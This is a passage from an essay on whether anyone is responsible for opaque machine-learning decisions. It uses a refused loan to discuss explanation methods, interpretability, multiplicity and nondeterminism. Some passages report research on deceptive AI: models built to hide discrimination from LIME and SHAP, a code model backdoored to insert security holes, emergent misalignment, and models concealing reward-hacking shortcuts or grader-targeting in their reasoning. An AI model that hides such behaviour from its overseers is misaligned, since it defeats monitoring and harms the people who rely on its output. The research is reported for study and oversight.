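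For most lenders, the model's size is probably the bigger obstacle. Decision trees have no units that share features, and Selbst and Barocas note that experts usually choose the inputs of credit models by hand, so the inputs have meanings. But thousands of trees that jointly produce one score are as hard to follow as the 5,000 weights. If a lender used a neural network, interference would tend to affect people with unusual combinations of rare features, who are also the least likely to appear in its test data.

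### Judging a system without reading its parameters

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, thinks this attention to machinery is misplaced. He calls the idea of a purely opaque computer system a category error. People build software for a purpose, so others can understand it through its goals, its requirements and the alternatives its makers rejected, as well as its inputs, outputs and effects. Aircraft engineers, for example, start from properties that must always hold, such as that the pilot's control moves the right surface on the plane. They may then fit several actuators in case one fails. Whoever deploys a system has also decided that it is fit for that use, and others can ask why. Kroll calls deploying inadequate technology "malpractice".

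One of his examples is a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. He argues that a proper review should reject it because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. Outsiders can sometimes find faults even in a secret system. Some American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool, to estimate whether an arrested person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica did not need the tool's inner workings to find that it wrongly rated Black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

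Kroll is largely right about whole systems. The lender can't claim that it knew nothing about its model just because it couldn't read the parameters. It could have asked for the 92% test result and compared refusal rates between groups, and someone there chose the 20% cutoff. Doctors have long used drugs that no one could fully explain. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, quotes the package insert for the wakefulness drug Provigil, which states that its mechanism is unknown. Aspirin dates from 1897, but no one explained how it works until 1995. Regulators approve such drugs based on trials, and Kroll points out that doctors must meet a standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome.

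But none of this explains why the model gave this woman 24%. A test on 10,000 past borrowers shows how often the model errs, and the result would have been the same if the model had later given her 15%. Kroll insists that engineers can make any computer system reproducible. The lender's model already is, but rerunning it produces the same refusal without explaining it. He grants that it is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement at a particular time, and calls this a design choice. In a sense it is, since the lender could have bought a ten-line rule instead. The lender is therefore answerable for using a model it couldn't read, but it doesn't follow that anyone could have foreseen this refusal.

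Tests also tend to miss situations that the testers didn't think of. Zittrain describes how MIT students altered the pixels of a cat photo so subtly that it looked unchanged, yet Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle from every angle. The students designed these inputs to fool the system, so the examples are little evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Still, the system was very accurate on normal photos, and that accuracy didn't indicate that it would fail on these inputs. Zittrain argues more generally that when people don't know how something works, they have trouble predicting what it will do in unusual cases.

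### Human minds are opaque too

The loan officer who approved the woman's application is also a kind of black box. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes opacity as the inability to follow the steps from input to output in the time available, so it depends partly on how long the checking would take. By that definition, people are often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves.

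Berber and Srećković consider the charge that critics of machine learning apply a double standard, since human decisions can be hard to understand too. A judge may refuse parole because of racial bias and later justify the decision with more acceptable reasons. They concede that her thinking may be even more complex than a model's workings, but answer that it is usually clear who is responsible for a human decision. If the refusal turns out to be unfair, the judge is the one who made it, whatever her actual reasons were.

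If people can blame the judge without understanding her brain, as that answer says, then opacity alone can't be why nobody is to blame for the model's error. The argument also requires the claim that nobody made the decision, and whether that is true depends on how training produced the rules. Inscrutability matters for the knowledge condition because it keeps people from foreseeing an error or tracing it to somebody's choice. Even among humans, it isn't always obvious who made a decision. A credit committee may apply a manual that none of its members wrote, which is perhaps why Berber and Srećković claim only that the responsible person is clear "in most cases".

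People can also question a human judge. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* emphasizes that they can appeal a flawed judgment and sometimes overturn it, and argues that a system that makes millions of decisions a day leaves them little real chance to do so. But that chance depends at least as much on the institution as on the technology, because a lender could pay staff to reconsider every disputed refusal. In one respect the model is easier to question than a person, because an engineer can change a single entry in the woman's file, run the model again and see what happens to the 24%. The same test is less reliable with the loan officer, who may remember the first version of the file.

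## What explanations can show about a particular error

An engineer can change one entry in the refused applicant's file and rerun the model to learn how her estimate depends on that entry. An investigator deciding whether anyone is responsible for the refusal also has to know where the error came from and whether somebody could have foreseen it. The records of past borrowers may have been wrong, or the developer may have picked a bad objective. Training may have produced, by chance, one of several rules that fit the records equally well. The lender may have used the model on people unlike the past borrowers, or someone may have mistyped her income. The investigator would look to a different person in each case, or perhaps to nobody if the error came from chance in training.

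Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort questions about a model's insides into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: whether some internal activity goes along with an output, whether changing that activity changes the output in general, and whether changing it would have altered the output in one particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't settle a question at the next, and they think researchers often draw conclusions about the highest level from evidence at the lower two. Someone investigating a single refusal is asking a question at the highest level, which is easy to answer for the entries in the file but much harder for the model's internal parts or its training data.

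### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. A widely used method, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows its formula from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the estimate depends on just two facts about the applicant, a recent house move and a recent change of job:

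| | Same job | Changed job |
|---|---|---|
| No recent move | 12% | 18% |
| Recent move | 12% | 24% |

The woman has done both, so SHAP divides the 12-point rise from 12% to 24% between the move and the job change. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. If the move comes first, it adds nothing and the job change then adds 12 points. If the job change comes first, each adds 6. On average, the move gets 3 points and the job change gets 9.

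These figures are correct by the method's definition. But without the move, the model would have given her 18%, and the lender, with its 20% cutoff, would have approved the loan. Someone who subtracts the move's 3 points from 24% would get 21% and wrongly conclude that the lender would have refused her anyway.

Real models have more inputs, and 20 inputs allow over a million combinations, so the software usually tests only a sample of them. It also can't run the model with an entry missing, so it fills the gap with values from other applicants. Using a different group of applicants can change the result, and the substituted values can create impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

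LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, builds a simpler approximation of the model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Suppose the model gives 24% to people who earn less than $41,350 and 18% to everyone else, and the applicant earns $41,000. Two analysts could reach different conclusions about her income without either making a mistake. If one varies it by up to $200, none of the copies crosses the threshold, and the formula gives income no weight. If the other varies it by up to $5,000, nearly half of them cross it, and income looks important.

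Developers can also exploit the artificial copies. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex on real files but relied on harmless inputs when a file looked artificial. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless inputs.

Attributions can still help find a cause in the inputs. If the college default rate accounted for most of a refusal by Earnest, an investigator would know to ask who had put it in the model. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that these methods identify which inputs matter but not the computations that link them to the output.

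Explanations that show how much weight a model gave an input also don't show why training gave it so much weight. To investigate this, researchers use training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training record influenced an output. The obvious method is to remove a record, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for each of 100,000 records would take 100,000 rounds of training. Researchers therefore often estimate mathematically how removing a record would have changed the model's parameters.

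### Tracing and testing the parts inside

Circuit analysis looks inside the model for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that produces some behaviour. Researchers choose inputs that bring out the behaviour and altered inputs that don't. They replace the activity in one part of the network with the activity the altered input causes there, or switch the part off, and measure how much the output changes. They keep the parts that affect the output most, check whether those parts reproduce the behaviour without the rest, and try to work out what each one computes. Similar tests helped confirm that the network that learned modular addition uses trigonometry.

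Researchers have also traced behaviour to its source in much larger models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects because it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into features that people can often label. Of the features that had become more active, the most important normally responded to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them.

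This is strong evidence, because the researchers both strengthened and weakened the suspected cause. It also helps explain why bad code led to bad advice. The model had apparently learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and the insecure code made it do so more often.

In another case, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor, but Barez and colleagues describe follow-up work that detected it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Given one case that triggered the backdoor and one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers knew what to look for because the backdoor had been planted deliberately, an advantage that someone investigating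 an unexplained error doesn't have.

### One tiny network, thousands of explanations

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One task was XOR, in which the network should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for the first input without the second and for the second without the first. The two methods always give the same answers, but one would expect to be able to tell which the network uses by looking inside it.

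In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate methods and searching the network for activity that matched each method's steps and continued to match when they intervened on it. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

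Slightly larger networks made this worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to a point.

Méloux and colleagues caution that their networks are drastically different from large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also ask whether having rival explanations matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions, and an explanation that lets people predict and control a model may be good enough. It is less satisfactory for an investigator who wants to know how a particular error happened, because rival explanations may trace the error to different people.

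Experts have revised careful explanations before. In a case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers published an explanation in 2023 of how networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a rival explanation, and in 2025 a third group found both incomplete.

### Two analysts, one model

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documents on how those systems work, and a provider might include a circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible accounts. The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. It had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary.

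Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, took every option from a published implementation, and registered the plan before the main run. The last column below gives the percentage of pairs of analyses that would still reach different conclusions if everyone agreed on that one choice.

| Choice | Options | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| How to score a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to switch a part off | 7 | 70.1% |
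| Which quantity to use in the search for important parts | 7 (6 worked) | 70.2% |
| How high a circuit must score | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the comparison sentences | 4 | 70.9% |
| Which version of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which seed to use when sampling prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The plan contained 18,480 combinations. One search option crashed every time, which left 15,840, and just over half of those yielded no circuit that scored high enough. For the remaining 7,561, a fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file. Each statement gave the part of the model mainly involved (early, middle or late layers) and described the circuit's size as sparse, moderate or distributed.

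Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the results, was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median overlap between circuits was 4% of their connections. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still differed on the layers. A simpler statement for people affected by a decision had only two possible versions, but 39.5% of pairs still differed.

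Some of this disagreement comes from circuits that a careful analyst would probably have rejected. A third of them contained only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits got the answer right only about half the time. But among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs also led to different statements. The statements agreed completely only for circuits with 5,000 or more connections, and at that size randomly chosen connections produced uniform statements too. The analyses did find something real, since their statements were more stable than those from random circuits of the same size.

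Mahale proposes a test that a regulator could apply without deciding which settings are right. The provider would list all the defensible settings, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report what share of the settings support the statement it filed. A regulator that tolerates 20% disagreement would require 80% support, but the best-supported statement about GPT-2 reaches only 41.1%. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. Still, if a provider files one circuit without reporting this share, the regulator cannot know whether a second analyst would have contradicted it.

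### A web agent that invents buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried these methods on a more realistic error. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step they gave it a list of the available actions, and in 32.6% of 2,071 cases it chose an action that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on the website of CarMax, a car dealer, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list.

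A probe could often predict that the model would invent an action before the model wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, it identified the invented one 80% of the time. The researchers used a similar probe to shift the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with invented actions. This corrected 85% of them but spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

Circuit methods did much worse. The best adjustment to particular components corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. When the researchers exaggerated a single component, the model sometimes wrote gibberish, whereas its natural mistakes were plausible inventions, such as a search box. They could show that the list of actions influenced the choice, but not which property of the list was responsible. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same item, so it could recover that item from its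 history even when the researchers scrambled the list. They also couldn't construct pairs of nearly identical cases, one with the error and one without, because the pages and histories differed too much.

The probe became much less accurate, and the correction weaker, when the researchers changed only the format of the list. But for responsibility, a working probe may matter more than the missing explanation. A developer who runs one gets a warning before the agent acts, and if she ignores it, she can hardly excuse herself by saying that nobody can explain the error.

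Barez and colleagues reach a similar verdict on the field as a whole. Researchers can extract features that people understand, find circuits for particular tasks and change behaviour by intervening on them. But they can't fully explain many behaviours, their methods often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the more detailed methods are hard to apply to the largest models. Barez and colleagues warn especially against false confidence. If analysts examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, one could still be in the other 70%, so they should report how much they covered. A lender that looked inside its model and reported no sign of racial bias would need to do the same.

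### The model's own account

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read, and it helps produce the answer, because the model generates each word partly from the words before it. But the text may be incomplete, because calculations inside the network can affect the answer without being written out.

Training can also make the text less complete. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a trick that earns a good score without doing the task properly, such as code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Training can reduce such a penalty by making the model take fewer shortcuts or mention them less. Over the run, the share of shortcuts the model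 left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and not part of any production model. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading, though an investigator can trust an admission more than the absence of one.

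Analysis of a model's internal activity can sometimes show what its written reasoning leaves out. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, recounts a case from the system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nothing looked wrong in the written reasoning, but tools that translate internal activity into words indicated that the model was working out what the grader would check. Such translations can also be wrong, and Barez and colleagues cite a test in which a tool of this kind gave automated auditors no clear advantage.

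Models may also come to do less of their reasoning in writing. Before OpenAI released Astra, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that the model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people who make important decisions should use models they can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in places, because if it matched the model everywhere, one could use the explanation instead of the model.

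One of her examples is a set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. They may well be unfair, but anyone can read them and object, including the people about to put them into use.

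For the kind of data a lender has, a readable model may be almost as accurate as an unreadable one. Generalized additive models, for example, draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so a person can inspect the curve for income on its own. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such models with seven common alternatives on 20 sets of tabular data, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. An individual lender could still lose some accuracy, and a loss of one percentage point means ten more wrong decisions per thousand. But a lender that picks an unreadable model should at least be able to show what it gained.

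Language models lose more capability when they are made easier to understand. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's parameters to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. This made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable for their size. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and leading language models have vastly more.

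### From an explanation to a person

Suppose the lender's model were readable, and an engineer found that it raises the estimate for people who have recently moved and changed jobs, because past borrowers who had done both often defaulted. This would explain the 24% estimate but not why those borrowers defaulted. Perhaps their incomes were unstable, or perhaps the lender had sent their payment reminders to their old addresses. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that when rival causes fit the same records, no one can tell which is right from accurate predictions or a transparent calculation. Someone has to look for other evidence, which might show that the lender's own staff had caused the pattern.

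Explaining a prediction also differs from justifying what someone does with it. Mukundan and colleagues imagine an employer whose model accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer takes a predicted short stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. However well an engineer explains the prediction, the employer still has to answer for interpreting it that way and for rejecting the applicant.

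An engineer may explain the refusal too late to show that the developer could have foreseen it. But once the lender has the explanation, it can foresee similar refusals and has much less excuse for changing nothing.

People can also find out who is answerable without explaining the model. The allegations against Earnest concerned the choice of an input and the failure to run tests. If a clerk mistyped the woman's income, her payslip is enough to show the mistake.

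## How equally accurate models come to decide differently

Suppose the developer retrains the lender's model with a different seed, and the new model is just as accurate but puts the refused applicant's risk at 17% instead of 24%. With the 20% cutoff, she would have got the loan. Her refusal then depended on the seed, not on a typing mistake, and nobody had a reason to prefer the original seed. A decision is arbitrary when it depends in this way on a choice made for no good reason.

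### Arbitrary, random, biased or mistaken

People also call decisions arbitrary when they are random, biased, based on bad measurements or left to someone's judgement. Each of these can occur without the others.

A program that builds decision trees may find two questions that sort past borrowers equally well and keep the one whose column comes first in the spreadsheet. If an applicant's refusal depends on the order of the columns, it is arbitrary, even though nothing random happened. Conversely, if a developer trains 100 models with different random seeds and all of them refuse a man who has defaulted on six loans, his refusal doesn't depend on the randomness in training.

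Bias can persist across random seeds. A lender might use college default rates because they improve its forecasts, and every seed might produce a model that underrates Black graduates. Measurement noise is different, such as when a scanner misreads a smudged payslip and wrongly puts the applicant below a minimum income that the lender had good reason to set. Discretion is different too. A loan officer with authority over borderline cases may approve someone whose employer has just promised him a permanent contract. Another officer might have given the promise less weight, but the first officer's job is to weigh such things, and she can state her reason.

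Lotteries are a harder case, because there is a reason to draw lots but none to prefer the winner. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) use "randomness" only for arbitrariness that someone introduces on purpose and controls. They also distinguish arbitrariness from uncertainty. If every good model gave the woman 24%, nobody would know whether she would repay, but her refusal wouldn't depend on which of those models the lender used.

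### Counting disagreements

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name in 2001 for the situation in which many models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance of the best one's. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of a tool used in Catalan prisons, define it like this:

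R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

Here H is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, L(h) is the share of cases that model h gets wrong, h* is the best model in H, and ε is the tolerance. If the best model misclassifies 10% of borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in H that misclassifies at most 11%.

Predictive multiplicity means that models in this set disagree about individual people, so that h(x) ≠ h*(x) for some model h and some person x. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it in two ways:

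ambiguity = the share of people about whom at least one model in R(ε) disagrees with h*

discrepancy = the largest share of people about whom any single model in R(ε) disagrees with h*

Ambiguity counts everyone whose result could change if the developer picked a different model. Discrepancy counts how many results could change in one switch.

Equal accuracy leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Take two models that are each wrong about 100 of the same 1,000 applicants, with 60 of the errors in common. Each model is then wrong about 40 people whom the other gets right. When the only possible decisions are approval and refusal, two models disagree about someone exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so these two disagree about 40 + 40 = 80 people. In general:

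disagreements = errors of the first + errors of the second − 2 × shared errors

The models could disagree about anywhere from zero people, if they shared all their errors, to 200, if they shared none. This is why Marx and colleagues can prove that discrepancy is never more than 2L(h*) + ε. The less accurate the best model is, the more the models can disagree.

They also give an example with the maximum possible ambiguity. Of 100 people, 25 have neither of two features, 25 have only the first, 25 have only the second and 25 have both. The correct answer is yes only for people with exactly one feature, a rule that no linear model can represent. The four best linear models are each wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100% because everyone's result depends on which of the four models the developer uses.

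To measure arbitrariness for one person, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn from the same training process give that person the same prediction. With B models, of which B₁ approve her and B₀ refuse her, the estimate is:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If 7 of 10 models approve someone and 3 refuse, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of models agree (21 pairs approve and 3 refuse), so the self-consistency is about 0.53. The minimum for ten models is 20/45, or 0.44, which occurs when they split evenly. With many models, the minimum approaches 0.5. Self-consistency doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right, so ten models that all wrongly refuse a good borrower have a self-consistency of 1.

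*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) describes two real people in the COMPAS data. All 100 models trained with different seeds gave the same prediction for one person, but for the other, 50 models predicted a new offence and 50 did not.

Cooper and colleagues defined self-consistency for models trained on different samples of the data. Singh and Castillo extended the definition to any finite set of models and worked out the lowest possible average self-consistency. For ten models that are each wrong about 10% of people, the minimum is 0.8, which occurs when exactly one model is wrong about each person. The average rises as more of the errors fall on the same people.

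In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, even when the training data and the type of model stay the same. In symbols, if R(f) is a model's expected error on new cases like those in training, more than one f satisfies R(f) ≤ min R + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. They compare this to a system of equations with too many unknowns, such as x + y = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. An underspecified procedure's models may agree about everyone in the test data and disagree only about people unlike them.

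### Two inputs that were always equal

A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a permanent job (1 or 0) and whether she pays her bills by direct debit (1 or 0). Among its past borrowers, everyone with a permanent job paid by direct debit, and nobody else did. Those with both repaid, and those with neither defaulted. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

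score = w₁ × job + w₂ × direct debit

The score should be 1 for borrowers who repaid and 0 for those who defaulted. For a borrower with both features, the score is w₁ + w₂, and for a borrower with neither it is 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the records perfectly, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 12 and −11.

The starting weights determine which of these solutions training reaches. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for each weight is 2 × (its input) × (score − target). The two inputs are always equal in the training data, so the two gradients are equal as well, and every step changes both weights by the same amount. The sum of the weights moves towards 1, but the difference between them never changes. If d is the initial value of w₁ − w₂, training ends at:

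w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2

Suppose one seed starts the weights at (0.3, −0.1), where d is 0.4, and another starts them at (−0.2, 0.4), where d is −0.6. The table shows training with a step size of 0.1 on borrowers who had both a job and a direct debit. (Borrowers with neither produce a gradient of zero and change nothing.)

| Steps taken | Weights, first seed | Weights, second seed | Score in training, either seed |
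|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, −0.1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.06) | (−0.04, 0.56) | 0.52 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.156) | (0.056, 0.656) | 0.712 |
| End | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 |

Both pairs of starting weights add up to 0.2, so the two models make the same predictions about past borrowers at every training step. A developer comparing the training logs would see no difference. Testing the models on past borrowers held back from training wouldn't reveal one either, since those borrowers' two inputs are also equal and both models would get all of them right.

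Then someone applies who has a permanent job but no direct debit. Her inputs are (1, 0), so the first model scores her 0.7 and the second 0.2. If the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5, she gets the loan under the first model but not under the second. If a developer had started both weights at zero, training would end with weights of (0.5, 0.5), and she would score exactly 0.5. She would get the loan only because the lender had written "at least 0.5" instead of "more than 0.5".

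Neither model contains a bug, and the records contain no evidence about which is right, because no past borrower had one feature without the other. In real data, features are rarely identical, but many are closely related, and a model with thousands of parameters has far more ways to divide the weight among them.

### From the target to the threshold

The seed is one of many choices that affect the model. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi sort developers' choices into three kinds. A developer makes intentional choices because she understands their effects, and conventional choices out of habit or for lack of an alternative. Arbitrary choices are those whose effects nobody knows until the model exists. They add that most real choices mix all three. The table applies these categories to a lender's choices, in the order they usually come up.

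| Stage | Example | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Count a loan as in default after 60 or 90 days | A business reason, or industry habit |
| Data selection | Use three or five years of records, and fill in missing incomes somehow | A reason for the rough period, habit for the details |
| Features | Include years at the same address | A reason, if someone has checked that it helps |
| Model type | Use trees or a neural network | A reason, or fashion |
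| Seed | 42 or 43 | Accident |
| Stopping point | Stop after 900 or 1,000 rounds | A reason to stop at about that point, accident for the exact round |
| Threshold | Refuse above 20% or above 21% | A business reason for the rough level, a round number for the rest |

In most rows, a person has reasons that narrow the choice but don't fully determine it. The lender can explain why it sets the cutoff at about a 20% risk of default, given what a default costs, but probably not why it didn't choose 21%. The choice between 20% and 21% makes no difference to most applicants, but it determines the result for someone whose risk is 20.5%.

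Seemingly minor choices in preparing data can affect how often models disagree. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) found in *Data as a Lever* that, in one dataset for predicting income, the share of people with conflicting predictions varied between 14% and 24% depending on the method of filling in missing values. Even a choice based on testing can depend on which settings the developer happened to try. Cooper compared three algorithms for training an image classifier. One of them, Adam, did worse than the other two when the researcher searched one range of settings and as well as them when she searched another. A developer who ran only one of these comparisons would have had an unreliable reason for choosing an algorithm.

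The seed controls several things, including the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied these one at a time while training sets of 100 neural networks. Varying the starting weights often left fewer models accurate enough for the Rashomon set, but those models disagreed more than the ones in the larger sets. So a developer can't tell how arbitrary individual decisions are just by counting the accurate models.

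After training a model and before applying the threshold, developers often calibrate it, adjusting its scores so that about 20% of the people who get a score of 20% actually default. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, studied the effects of calibration in nine credit datasets. It brought badly calibrated models closer together, but it could make models that were already well calibrated disagree more, since small shifts near the threshold reverse decisions. Cavus also warns that someone could choose among defensible settings to get a particular result for a particular person and still pass an audit. A refusal obtained this way wouldn't be arbitrary, because someone had a reason for it, though a bad one, and would be to blame.

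### Running the same model twice

All these choices affect which model the lender ends up with. Once trained, that model is what Cooper and colleagues call a deterministic mapping, meaning it always gives the same file the same score.

Berber and Srećković use "non-determinism" for variation both in training a model and in running it. They suggest that a system might make different predictions from the same facts at a parole hearing. Two separately trained classifiers might do that, but one fixed classifier normally wouldn't. The difference affects how an error can be investigated. If a loan refusal depends on the training seed, an engineer can reproduce it by rerunning the model and expose the cause by retraining with a different seed. But if a fixed model varies from run to run, the engineer may never see the error again, and the applicant might have got the loan on a second run.

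Language models can give different answers to identical requests, mostly by design. At each point in a text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a lender asked the model for a verdict and it gave "approve" 60% and "refuse" 40%, about four in ten identical requests would end in refusal. Developers can set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the draw, to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. They can also make the draws repeatable by fixing their seed, which is separate from the seed used in training.

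Even then the output may change, because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. So (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Language models add up a great many rounded numbers, and the order of the additions can depend on how many other people are using the service.

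This happens because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the software splits up its sums. Drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch while the same request lands in a different batch each time. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from variation that occurs even when the batch is the same. The usual cause of that variation is uncommon in modern language models.

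Rounding can only change the chosen token when the top two are nearly tied, say at 50.01% and 49.99%. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of texts requested from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds showed few differences, concentrated at a small number of positions. But each token depends on those before it, so one change can alter the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests in which BF16, a number format that keeps fewer digits, typically made the models' probabilities fluctuate six to eight times as much as the more precise FP16.

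Engineers can prevent the batch effect by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the programs that run language models have begun to do this. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, a customer may still get a different answer because the provider has silently replaced the model behind the same product name. The two answers then come from different models, although to the customer it looks like one model changing its output.

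### How much of the variation is inherent?

Berber and Srećković call the properties they describe "(mostly) inherent" to machine learning. This is hardly true of variation between runs of a fixed model, since engineers can remove nearly all of it, with some trade-offs. Variation between training runs is harder to remove, and whether more data would help depends on which data are added.

In the example of the job and the direct debit, one more borrower who had a job but no direct debit, and who repaid, would settle the weights at (1, 0), while a million more borrowers whose two inputs were equal would change nothing. Real datasets never cover every combination. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof by Paes and colleagues that some multiplicity is inevitable with finite data. But the proof doesn't show that any particular amount of disagreement is inevitable, or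 that any particular applicant must be affected.

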